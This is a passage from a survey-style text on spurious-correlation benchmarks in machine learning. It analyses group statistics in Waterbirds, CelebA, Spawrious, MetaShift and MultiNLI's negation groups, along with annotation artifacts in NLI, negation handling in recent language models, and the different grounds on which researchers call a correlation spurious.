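In CelebA's training set, 24.2% of women and 2.0% of men are blond. The test set is similar, at 20.2% and 2.3%. This is a problem for Yang and colleagues, who define a correlation as spurious if it holds in training but not in test, because the link between gender and hair color is then not spurious on the official test set. It becomes spurious only when the researcher weights the four groups equally or looks only at the worst one, and no split of CelebA has those proportions.

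The counts also show that gender is a weak predictor of the label in CelebA. Answering "blond" for every woman and "not blond" for every man is correct for the 22,880 blond women and the 66,874 non-blond men, or 55.1% of the training set. Always answering "not blond" is correct for 85.1%. Most women in CelebA are not blond either, so knowing only a person's gender does not improve on that constant answer. The attribute is far more useful in Waterbirds, where predicting from the background alone is 18 points more accurate than always answering "landbird".

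Yang and colleagues measure the strength of a correlation by normalized mutual information, which is 0 when attribute and label are independent and 1 when each determines the other:

$$\text{norm}\,I(A;Y) = \frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(Y) + H(A)}$$

Here I(A;Y) is the information the attribute and label share, and H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of each. The training counts give 0.67 for Waterbirds and 0.11 for CelebA.

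The rarity of blond men in the training set can explain why classifiers trained with ERM fail on them. A classifier that aims for average accuracy should answer "blond" only if the evidence from the hair outweighs the odds against that answer. Those odds are 5.7 to 1 across the training set but 48 to 1 among men, so the classifier should require stronger evidence to call a man blond, even if blond hair is equally recognizable on men and women. The 48 is the product of 5.7, because blond people are rare, and 8.4, because men's share of non-blond people is 8.4 times their share of blond people. The two factors have different sizes for a waterbird on land.

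| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always giving the commoner label | 76.8% | 85.1% |
| Accuracy of reading only the attribute | 95.0% | 55.1% |
| Normalized mutual information | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Rarest group | waterbird on land | blond man |
| Odds against its label from class sizes | 3.3 to 1 | 5.7 to 1 |
| Odds against its label from the attribute | 19 to 1 | 8.4 to 1 |
| Combined odds | 62 to 1 | 48 to 1 |

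The combined odds are similar, which helps explain why both benchmarks produce large gaps, but class imbalance contributes much more to those odds in CelebA. The correlation in CelebA is also one-sided. Being a man lowers the odds of being blond by a factor of 8.4, while being a woman raises them by a factor of only 1.8. The correlation therefore severely hurts accuracy on one group in CelebA and on two in Waterbirds.

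If this is right, a method that only balances the labels should help on CelebA and do little on Waterbirds, since it removes the label imbalance (a factor of 5.7 on CelebA and 3.3 on Waterbirds) but leaves the other factor in place. Yang and colleagues (2023) ran this comparison without group annotations. Sampling both labels equally often raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 74.1% on CelebA, but only from 69.1% to 70.0% on Waterbirds. A method that does well on CelebA may therefore have corrected for unbalanced classes while leaving the model's reliance on gender largely unchanged.

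Early training also differs. After one pass through the Waterbirds training data, Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, close to the background-only rule's scores. After one pass through CelebA, the figures were 94.6% and 25.0%. Gender or class sizes alone could not give an average near 94.6%, so the CelebA network had already learned a good deal about hair.

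### Correlations made with image generators

Newer benchmarks often use images generated entirely by software. For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated images of four dog breeds (bulldog, dachshund, labrador and corgi) in six settings (desert, jungle, dirt, snow, beach and mountain). They filled in a text template with a breed, setting, time of day, pose and fur color, and gave the result to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. A second model captioned each image, and they kept only the images whose captions contained the right keywords, such as "dog". The final dataset has 152,064 images. Judging by their example, the filter checks that a dog is present, which is easier than checking its breed.

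The collection supports two designs. In the one-to-one design, each breed has its own background in training. For example, 97% of the bulldogs in one part of the training data and 87% in another appear in the jungle, and the rest appear on a beach that all four breeds share. In the test set, each breed appears on a background it never had in training, usually one that was paired with a different breed.

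In the many-to-many design, two breeds share two backgrounds and the other two breeds share two others. At the hardest level, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on beaches and in snow during training, and labradors and corgis appear only on mountains and in deserts. The test set swaps the backgrounds between the two pairs of breeds. A classifier that uses only the background can identify the pair but not the breed, so it is right half the time in training. If it also uses the dog's appearance to choose between the two breeds in that pair, it classifies every training image correctly and every test image incorrectly.

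Lynch and colleagues also gave every breed the same number of images, so balancing the labels, which helped a lot on CelebA, cannot help here. Every method they tested reached 98% to 99% accuracy on new images with the training backgrounds. On the test backgrounds, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with ERM fell to 71–77% in the one-to-one design and 53–84% in the many-to-many design. No method exceeded 69% at the hardest many-to-many level.

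The three many-to-many levels differ in difficulty even though the correlation is perfect at each. They differ only in which breeds are paired with which backgrounds. Lynch and colleagues tried random combinations, picked the levels by how badly ERM did, and offer no theory of why some are harder. Controlling the strength of a correlation therefore does not control how hard it is to resist. The level names also need care, since Roder and Schweighofer report that the paper and the official code disagree about which many-to-many combinations belong to which level. They followed the code, and in their 2026 results ERM's worst-group accuracy at the three levels was 81.1%, 50.7% and 51.3%.

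Roder and Schweighofer built a similar benchmark, Spurious Vehicles, with a newer generator. It has 4,096 images of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road scenes, arranged many-to-many. Half of the 16 combinations appear only in training and the other half only in the test set, so classifiers must handle combinations they were not trained on. This is harder than handling rare combinations, as Waterbirds and CelebA require. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 9.5% and its average accuracy 37.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. Worst-group accuracy was 4.8% for Group DRO and 87.2% for Roder and Schweighofer's background-swapping method.

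Benchmark builders can also vary how quickly a network learns the spurious cue. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) offers two versions of SpuCoSun, a dataset with four labels and 16 groups. In one version, networks learn the spurious feature early in training. In the other, they learn it later, though still before the real feature. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 21.9% on the early version and 29.3% on the late one. A popular method that guesses the groups from a briefly trained model's errors scored 63.5% and 55.8%. According to Joshi and colleagues, Waterbirds and CelebA contain only cues that networks learn early, so they may overstate how well such methods work.

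### Correlations selected from ordinary photographs

A third approach is to leave the photographs unedited and control which ones enter the dataset. *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) starts from Visual Genome, about 113,000 photographs with tags for the objects in each. It groups the photographs of each class by tag, such as cats with sinks or dogs with surfboards, into 12,868 sets across 410 classes. In one test, a classifier must tell cats from dogs, with "indoor" or "outdoor" as the attribute. The training set always has 1,700 images, and the share of outdoor cats and indoor dogs is 12%, 6% or 1%. ERM's worst-group accuracy at these shares was 71.5%, 70.1% and 56.2%, respectively.

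At 1%, the two minority groups together have 17 photographs. The test set has only 576, or 144 per group if the groups are equal, so the standard error of each group's accuracy is about four points. The methods Liang and Zou compared ranged from 52.8% to 62.5% at that level, so most of the differences between them could be chance. Their version of ERM also oversamples rare contexts, so it is not quite the standard procedure and probably understates the damage.

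The cat and dog task that Yang and colleagues took from MetaShift is milder. Its smallest group is 8.6% of the training set, and ERM scored 82.1% on the worst group, compared with 85.1% for the best of 20 methods. Two papers that report a "MetaShift" score may therefore have used different datasets.

*NICO++* (2022) contains photographs of many kinds of object in the same set of contexts, such as dim light, grass or water. It was built to test classifiers on contexts absent from training. Yang and colleagues turned it into a group benchmark with 60 labels and six contexts, or 360 groups, some of them empty in training. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 35.0%, and the best method's was 38.0%. Two methods scored exactly 33.3% in all three runs and one scored exactly 25.0%, which suggests that the worst group has only a handful of test images. Yang and colleagues do not list spurious correlation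 among this dataset's problems, and *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) had to convert it into a spurious-correlation dataset.

Natural image collections do not always contain a strong correlation. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) introduces AnimalsMetaCoCo, a set of animal photographs, and describes it as more realistic than the paper's other three datasets but with correlations that may be less pronounced.

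### Built against found

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | Spawrious | MetaShift cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the strength | the builders, at 95% | the collection | the builders, at 87% to 100% | the builders, by leaving photographs out |
| Pictures | real birds on real scenes, pasted | untouched | generated | untouched |
| What changes with the attribute | color and texture of the scene | makeup, face, clothing and more | the scene, and anything the generator adds | furniture, boats and other objects |
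| Link outside the dataset | likely | unknown beyond celebrities | none intended | likely |

The third row shows the main weakness of found correlations. In CelebA, gender is a bundle of visible properties, and Sagawa and colleagues showed how closely some of them go together by training group DRO with "Wearing Lipstick" in place of "Male", plus four irrelevant attributes, for a total of 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the training used gender itself and 37.8% for ERM, so lipstick was a fairly good proxy for gender. This helps anyone trying to improve accuracy on blond men, but it also means that a low score on blond men does not identify which property the network responded to. In Waterbirds, that property must be in the pasted scene or at the seam between scene and bird.

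Benchmark builders can combine attributes deliberately. UrbanCars, which Joshi and colleagues include among their tests, has city and country cars on city and country backgrounds, with a second object from one of the two settings beside each car. Its eight groups let a researcher separate the effects of the two cues, which CelebA's four groups do not.

Whether the correlation exists outside the dataset matters most for models trained on other data. Roder and Schweighofer tested CLIP, which matches images to text, without training it on the benchmarks. Its worst-group accuracy was 31.5% on Waterbirds and between 79.6% and 92.4% on the six Spawrious tasks. They suggest that the gap arises because dogs are common in CLIP's training data and because waterbirds are tied to water, whereas bulldogs have no particular tie to jungles. Another possible reason is that "landbird" is an odd word for a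 model trained on captions, since CLIP did poorly on Waterbirds in general, with an average accuracy of only 60.0%. The result for Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, is better evidence for the tie to water. It scored 70.6% on the worst group when told to ignore the background, and its performance dropped significantly without that instruction.

Researchers have also begun to look for spurious correlations that vision-language models have already learned. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests these models on mistakes attributable to such correlations in general settings, without fixing a narrow task and its groups in advance. The best model answered 37.9% of the questions correctly.

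## MultiNLI split by negation words

The correlation in MultiNLI was unplanned, like the one in CelebA, but its origin is better known. It came from the people who wrote the dataset's sentences. The task, natural language inference, is to decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, is definitely true (entailment), definitely not true (contradiction), or might be true (neutral), given another sentence, the premise.

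### How crowd workers wrote the hypotheses

MultiNLI follows the method of SNLI, an earlier and larger dataset. Crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses for it, one per label. SNLI's premises are photo captions, while MultiNLI's come from several genres, including fiction, letters and telephone conversations.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) includes an SNLI example whose premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock.

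| Label | Hypothesis | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | make the premise vaguer |
| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | add a purpose |
| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | negate |

Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers adopted such methods to write quickly, and they call the resulting patterns annotation artifacts. Some of the habits probably came from the instructions. The SNLI guidelines illustrated entailment with a hypothesis about "animals outdoors", and both words later proved typical of entailed hypotheses. But the guidelines' example of a contradiction described two dogs on a couch and contained no negation, so the workers seem to have started using negation on their own. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals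 and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) suggests they used it because it was easy. If the premise describes a boy in a pool, a worker can simply write that nobody is in a pool. In SNLI, every hypothesis that contains "nobody is" is a contradiction.

### Classifiers that never see the premise

If the hypothesis alone gives away the label, a classifier can do well without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues tested this with fastText, a simple classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words and adjacent word pairs. Trained on hypotheses alone, it labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. MultiNLI has two test sets, one with the same genres as the training data and one with new genres. The classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3% on them, compared with 35.4% and 35.2% for the most common label. (The pairs that such a classifier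 gets wrong later became a "hard" test set.)

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten inference datasets. On six of them, it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
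| SNLI | crowd workers | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI, same genres | crowd workers | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | templates filled from existing annotations | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | science questions and answers turned into statements | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | automatic systems | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | premises with words replaced by paraphrases | 61.1% | 57.5% |

On the other four datasets, the network gave every pair the most common label. Relative gains were largest on the two datasets written by crowd workers, but human writers are not the only source of artifacts. On SPR, the network beat the best published score, 80.6%, without seeing a premise. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) also finds hypothesis-only artifacts in pairs written by large language models. The clues differ from those in SNLI. For example, the capitalized word "There" strongly predicts entailment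 in the generated data but not in SNLI, perhaps because the models copied it from examples in their prompts.

### Which words give the label away

To find the telltale words, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

$$\text{PMI}(w, y) = \log \frac{p(w, y)}{p(w)\,p(y)} = \log \frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

The score is zero if the label is equally common among hypotheses with and without the word, and positive if it is more common among those with the word. About a third of all pairs are contradictions, so if three quarters of the hypotheses with some word are contradictions, the word's score for contradiction is log(0.75/0.333), or 0.81 with natural logarithms.

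Rare words are a problem because a word that occurs five times, always in contradictions, gets the highest possible score, 1.10. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count. The rare word then has 105 of 305 occurrences in contradictions, and its score drops to 0.03. The score of a word with 7,500 of its 10,000 occurrences in contradictions barely changes, from 0.81 to 0.79.

The strongest indicators of contradiction included "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". Others had nothing to do with negation. In SNLI, "sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and workers used "cat" to contradict captions about dogs. None of these words is very frequent. Even the most common of MultiNLI's top five contradiction words occurs in only 7.6% of its contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the artifacts are diverse and that workers used several methods.

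### Six groups

Sagawa and colleagues based an attribute on one of these artifacts, namely whether the hypothesis contains any of the four negation words above. Combining this attribute with the three labels gives six groups.

The official MultiNLI test labels are available only through an online leaderboard, which does not report accuracy by group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore pooled the training and development data, shuffled them, and put 50% into a new training set, 20% into a validation set and 30% into a test set. They made the validation and test sets unusually large to measure accuracy on rare groups.

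| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, no listed word | 57,498 | 22,814 | 34,597 |
| Contradiction, listed word | 11,158 | 4,634 | 6,655 |
| Entailment, no listed word | 67,376 | 26,949 | 40,496 |
| Entailment, listed word | 1,521 | 613 | 886 |
| Neutral, no listed word | 66,630 | 26,655 | 39,930 |
| Neutral, listed word | 1,992 | 797 | 1,148 |
| **Total** | 206,175 | 82,462 | 123,712 |

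The shuffled data total 412,349 pairs, so they must include both official development sets, one of which contains only genres absent from the original training set. The new test set therefore no longer measures how well a model performs on unfamiliar genres. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) reports that only 380 crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, and a random shuffle spreads each worker's habits across the training and test data.

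In the counts from LaBonte and colleagues, about 7% of training pairs contain a listed negation word, and about three quarters of these are contradictions, so the correlation is strong but covers few examples. The three labels are almost equally common, so class imbalance does not add to the difficulty as it does in CelebA. A rule that predicts "contradiction" when a pair contains a listed word and "entailment" otherwise is right on 38.1% of the training pairs, compared with 33.4% for always predicting "entailment". The normalized mutual information between attribute and label is 0.04, lower than for Waterbirds or CelebA.

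The rule's gain of 4.7 points is about a quarter of the 18.5 points by which fastText beat always guessing the most common label on familiar genres. The two figures come from different splits of the data, but most of the information about the label in the hypotheses probably comes from something other than these four words.

### Which group is worst

A model that treats the listed words as a sign of contradiction can miss contradictions that lack them, or wrongly predict contradiction when they appear in entailed or neutral hypotheses. In their introduction, Sagawa and colleagues give contradictions without negation words as the example of a group on which such a model would do poorly.

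Contradictions without a listed negation word make up 27.9% of the training set, so a model trained with ERM should learn to classify them. The absence of these words is also weak evidence against contradiction, since it divides the odds of contradiction by only 1.2, whereas the presence of one multiplies them by 6.4. The groups that run against the correlation are the entailed and neutral pairs with a listed word, which together make up 1.7% of the training set.

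In most measurements, the worst group is neutral pairs with negation words. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, report that this tends to be so for standard models. Sun and colleagues' ERM model had the same worst group, as did the BERT and RoBERTa models of Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) in *UNMASK*. Those two models scored 62.1% and 71.3% on it, but the group had only 87 pairs, so each score has a standard error of about five points. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM model had an average accuracy of 82.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 65.7%. In a later comparison, they report a worst-group accuracy of 66.4% for ERM, with a standard error of 1.6 points. That error fits the 886 entailed test pairs with a listed negation word better than the 1,148 neutral ones, so entailment may have been the worst group in that run, or they may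 have used the smallest group's size for every standard error.

Models usually do better on entailment examples with a listed negation word, which is a little surprising because that group is the smaller one. One possible reason is that an entailed hypothesis often repeats words from its premise, and models also treat word overlap as a sign of entailment. The overlap would then partly offset the effect of the negation word.

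Jones and colleagues also let a BERT model abstain when its confidence was low. When the model answered every question, its accuracy was 65% in the worst group and 77% in the second-worst. When it answered only the half it was most confident about, its accuracy was 75% and 95%. The model was therefore confident in many of its worst-group mistakes. We would expect this if it had learned a misleading cue, although wrong labels in the test data would have a similar effect.

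The benchmark is less settled as a test of remedies. Group DRO's large gain over ERM did not recur in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, where group DRO scored 69.3% and ERM scored 69.5%.

### What the four words leave out

Gururangan and colleagues illustrate a negated contradiction with a woman who is "not taking money for any of her sticks." The sentence contains none of the four words, so under the benchmark's rule it would count as having no negation. The same is true of "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later," a MultiNLI contradiction quoted in the 2019 study of influence functions.

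Other researchers have drawn up different lists. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) includes a negation test built around strong negation words such as "no", "not", "nothing" and "never". Ravuru and Srivastava's list has 21 entries, including "not", "none" and contractions such as "don't", but not "nobody". To build it, they had a language model propose surface patterns as short pieces of code, ran the code on 5,000 MultiNLI pairs split equally among the labels, and kept the patterns reliably associated with a label. The table compares their list with the benchmark's.

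| | Four words | 21 words |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions that contain a listed word | 16.3% | 31.6% |
| Pairs with a listed word that are contradictions | 76.1% | 53% |
| Odds ratio for contradiction | 7.4 | 2.9 |
| All pairs that contain a listed word | 7.1% | about 20% |
| Entailed and neutral pairs with a listed word, as a share of all pairs | 1.7% | about 9% |

The longer list covers negation much better but predicts the label less well. The four-word attribute is therefore a poor measure of whether a hypothesis is negated. Its strength as a spurious attribute depends on selecting a few words that are unusually strong signs of contradiction. With the longer list, the two minority groups would be about five times as large, and ERM would probably do better on them.

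By these figures, roughly 18% of the contradictions in the "no negation" group contain "not" or another negation from the longer list. If a model reacts to "not" as it does to "never", its mistakes on neutral hypotheses with "not" are counted in the group of neutral pairs without negation. That group has nearly 40,000 test examples, so the mistakes hardly affect its accuracy and do not affect the worst-group score.

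The benchmark also has no attribute for the other artifacts that Gururangan and colleagues described. In MultiNLI, vague words such as "some" and "various" are typical of entailed hypotheses, and "because" is typical of neutral ones. Hypothesis length is also related to the label, though less in MultiNLI than in SNLI. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral. Workers also seem to have written some entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise: 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A model could rely on all these clues and still have similar accuracy in all six groups, provided that the clues are equally useful with and without a listed negation word.

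### Negation is also evidence

In Waterbirds, we can change the background without changing the bird, but adding "never" to a hypothesis in MultiNLI often changes the correct label. A model whose predictions stayed the same whenever someone added or removed a negation word would be a bad model of inference.

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, give a formula for how negation should count in simple cases. Let p be +1 for a sentence that affirms an event and −1 for one that denies it. Let m be 1 if the premise and the hypothesis concern the same event, and 0 if they do not. Then

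$$r = m \cdot p_{\text{premise}} \cdot p_{\text{hypothesis}}$$

where r = +1 means entailment, r = −1 contradiction and r = 0 neutral. If the premise is that John did not visit a place and the hypothesis is that he did, r is 1 × (−1) × (+1) = −1, a contradiction. If the hypothesis names a different place, m is 0 and the pair is neutral, whatever either sentence denies.

The formula also explains the errors in the two minority groups. A model that reads a negated hypothesis as a contradiction uses only the last factor and ignores the premise, which is what makes the cue spurious. It fails on neutral pairs, where m is 0 and the negation should have no effect. It also fails when premise and hypothesis are both negated, because the two minus signs cancel and the correct label is entailment. But a model that ignored negation entirely would also do badly, since it would mistake many negated contradictions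 for entailments, and these belong to a group with 6,655 test pairs. The benchmark therefore penalizes both errors, at least when they are large.

The formula covers only a small part of natural language inference. It requires the subject, verb and object to match exactly, and it doesn't cover contradictions without negation, such as when dogs are running through a field in one sentence and sitting on a couch in the other.

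### Negation in recent models

Models trained on MultiNLI still rely on negation words. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models still used for this benchmark, and then had GPT-4o rewrite test sentences to remove a cue without changing the correct label. A second language model checked the rewrites, and in an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept their label. Removing the negation words lowered the predicted probability of contradiction by an average of 7.9 percentage points. Both models relied on the cue in all three training runs.

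Other cues had larger effects. Shortening hypotheses that were much longer than their premises lowered the probability of the neutral label by 11.1 points, and reducing word overlap lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points. Ravuru and Srivastava note that a rewrite can remove several cues at once, so each figure is an upper limit on the effect of a single cue. RoBERTa was also unaffected by three narrower contradiction patterns that BERT used, such as "no" or "none" in the hypothesis combined with "there" or "is" in the premise.

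Large language models usually do natural language inference from a prompt, without training on MultiNLI, so they need not have learned its correlation between negation words and contradiction. Doan and colleagues tested seven such models on invented events, using "did not" as the negation. Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini Instruct and Gemma 3 12B were right more than 85% of the time on every test. The other four stayed below 60% when the two sentences described different events and the correct answer was "cannot be determined", which is also the judgment that neutral pairs with negation words require. But the test also included pairs without any negation, so these four models may simply tend not to answer "cannot be determined".

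In other tasks, recent models tend to make the opposite mistake and ignore negation. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models sentences to complete, such as one about an animal that is not an amphibian, and checked which of two answers each model preferred. Accuracy was 92% to 97% without negation and 45% to 58% with it, where chance is 50%. Negation shifted the models' preferences in the right direction at least 95% of the time, but often not far enough to change the answer. Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to late attention layers that promote words associated with the negated concept. Disabling these layers raised accuracy on the negated sentences to 64% to 69%.

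Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found the same tendency in commercial models. They inserted a negation into questions that a model had answered correctly and counted how often it repeated its original answer, for example "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%, and the rates for all eight models tested ranged from 37% to 71%. The open-source models repeated their original answers more often when they had been more confident in them. Some of these repetitions may be less serious than they look, since it is odd to ask for any city other than Madrid, and a model may take the "not" for a mistake.

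## Choosing which attribute to call spurious

Gururangan and colleagues found many patterns in MultiNLI that predict the label, and Sagawa and colleagues based their groups on one of them, negation. Nothing in the procedure favored negation over hypothesis length or the word "because". Sagawa and colleagues say they use "prior knowledge" of spurious correlations to define groups, and their released scripts let a user pick another spurious attribute for CelebA or MultiNLI.

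Advice to practitioners also leaves the choice to subject experts. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) includes a checklist in which developers use clinical expertise to flag variables, such as an instrument associated with a particular stage of a disease, that may accompany an outcome but are implausible causes of it.

### The same photographs with the roles exchanged

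Suppose someone wants to sort the Waterbirds photographs by habitat and worries that a classifier will use the bird instead of the background. The background is now the label, and the bird is the spurious attribute. The four groups still have 3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057 training photographs, and the normalized mutual information between label and attribute is still 0.67 because that measure is symmetric. A rule that uses only the bird is right on 95.0% of the photographs and scores 0% in its worst group, as the background-only rule does in the original benchmark. We therefore can't decide from these figures which property a model should use.

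The exchange does change how hard the rare groups are. The table gives the odds against the correct answer for a classifier that uses only the attribute.

| Group | Label is the bird | Label is the background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 62 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| Landbird on water | 5.7 to 1 | 19 to 1 |

In the original benchmark, waterbirds on land are much the harder of the two rare groups. In the exchanged one, the two are level.

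In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) used other images with two correlated attributes and trained networks to name each attribute. In one training set, each handwritten digit nearly always had its own color. On test images that mixed digits and colors evenly, a network trained to name the digit was right 50.3% of the time, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on evenly mixed images. For naming the color, the figures were 99.97% and 100%. The results were similar for degraded photographs of objects, where the kind of damage went with the kind of object. Training on these instead of evenly mixed photographs lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 22.7% for naming the object, but only from 99.6% to 98.3% for naming the damage.

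Nam and colleagues conclude that a correlation does harm only when the unwanted attribute is easier to learn than the label. A benchmark on which ERM fails therefore contains such an attribute, but ease of learning is no reason to call it illegitimate. Their definition of a biased dataset assumes a set of "intended" decision rules, which the researcher has to supply.

Researchers also exchange the roles in practice. In CelebA, gender is the nuisance. Benchmarks for gender bias instead compare a model's outputs on images of women and men, so gender is what they set out to study, and *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) treats other features that go with gender in the images as the spurious ones. If g is the gender, b such a feature and o the output, then

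$$p(o \mid g) = \int p(o \mid g, b)\, p(b \mid g)\, db$$

If the women in the images are more often indoors than the men, p(b | g) differs between the genders. A model that responds to rooms but not to gender will then appear biased.

### Four grounds for calling a correlation spurious

If the data do not determine which attribute is spurious, researchers must choose it on other grounds. Bell and Wang cataloged these grounds. They searched Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers, for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers that had an open-access copy and at least one citation. They drew 200 at random, discarded irrelevant papers and low-quality preprints, and added 16 works from the bibliographies, which left 65. Both coded these independently and then agreed on a list of grounds. With a research assistant, they applied the list to the other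 513 papers, of which 222 were relevant, for a total of 287.

| Ground | What a model should use | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | correlations that hold in unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | correlations that matter to the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | only correlations that do no social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness | correlations that a person would use for the task | 53 | 18% |

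The shares add up to more than 100% because a paper could count under several grounds. The search probably missed papers that discuss the same problem only as "dataset bias" or "group robustness", so the shares are rough.

Sometimes an attribute is spurious on all four grounds. Bell and Wang describe a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that had learned to recognize a metal token that technicians place on the patient. The token has nothing to do with the lungs, technicians at another hospital put it elsewhere, a physician would ignore it, and a wrong diagnosis can hurt someone. The attributes in the three standard benchmarks are less clear-cut, and the four grounds seem to apply to them as follows.

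| Ground | Background in Waterbirds | Gender in CelebA | Negation in MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | spurious on the balanced test set, probably not in nature | legitimate on the official test set | spurious in text from other sources |
| Relevance | spurious | spurious | legitimate |
| Harmfulness | no objection | spurious | no objection |
| Human-likeness | legitimate when the bird is hard to see | spurious | legitimate if read with the premise |

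No attribute is spurious on all four grounds, and no ground gives the same clear answer for all three attributes. Several of the entries are also open to dispute. A birdwatcher who sees a distant shape on a lake will take the lake into account, so it is odd to call the background a cue that people would not use. Gender is a protected attribute, and a classifier that relies on it does worse on blond men, but Bell and Wang doubt that the link between gender and hair color causes much harm through stereotyping. (CelebA also records gender as a yes-or-no label, which is itself open to question.)

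Relevance depends on the list of labels, though it looks like the most natural ground for calling the background spurious in Waterbirds. Bell and Wang give the example of an ImageNet photograph labeled "tench", a kind of fish, in which an angler holds the catch. ImageNet has no label for "angler" or "person", so everything except the fish counts as irrelevant. With a different list, the angler would be the subject.

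The most common reason for calling an attribute spurious is that its correlation with the label does not generalize. This criterion is of little help in choosing an attribute for a group benchmark, because worst-group accuracy allows for every mixture of the groups, including mixtures in which the attribute no longer predicts the label or predicts the opposite one. Any attribute combined with the label to define the groups therefore fails to generalize to some of the allowed test sets.

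### When the label depends on the attribute

Negation, unlike a background, can change the correct answer. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes the difference with two probabilities. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an example would lose its label if we replaced the feature with something else that fits. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that an example without the feature, and with a different label, would gain the label if we added the feature.

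For the background in Waterbirds, both PN and PS are zero. Negation has a high PN and a low PS. Its PN is high because removing "not" often changes the label. For example, if the premise is that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" is a contradiction, but without the "not" we cannot tell the label. Its PS is low because adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis seldom makes it a contradiction. Both probabilities are averages over contexts, so negation can have a high PN and still be unnecessary in a particular pair. If the premise is that a woman was happy and the hypothesis is that she angrily remarked "This will not work!", the pair is a contradiction with or without the "not".

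Joshi, Pan and He define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS, where PS is its probability of sufficiency, so irrelevant features and necessary ones both count as spurious. A good model should ignore an irrelevant feature, but it has to use a necessary one in combination with other features.

Joshi, Pan and He tested how an irrelevant feature and a necessary one affect training on MultiNLI. The irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to some hypotheses, and the necessary one was word overlap between premise and hypothesis. They split the examples by each feature, trained a RoBERTa model on one side with the labels balanced, and tested it on both sides. Accuracy was about the same on both sides of the punctuation split. But models trained on pairs with high overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially entailed ones, although overlap had not predicted the label in their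 training data. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of pair require different knowledge. For example, a model needs to know something about the climate to see that a man who lives in northern Canada lives somewhere cold.

They place negation in the same class as word overlap. If that is right, equal accuracy with and without the attribute is a fair goal for Waterbirds, but a model could still have an accuracy gap on MultiNLI even if it has learned no false association with negation.

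### Whether every word is spurious

A way to avoid picking attributes is to declare them all spurious. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, do this for language understanding. In what they call a competency problem, no single feature on its own gives any information about the label:

$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{\text{number of labels}} \quad \text{for every feature } x_i$$

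Gardner and colleagues mostly take the features to be words. The word "amazing" is more common in favorable film reviews than in unfavorable ones, but it can also occur in a sarcastic or negated sentence, and a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. They see the correlation as a fact about how often reviewers use a word, not about how sentences get their meaning. They grant that it is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews, but they want to test whether a machine understands language, so their definition also depends on a purpose.

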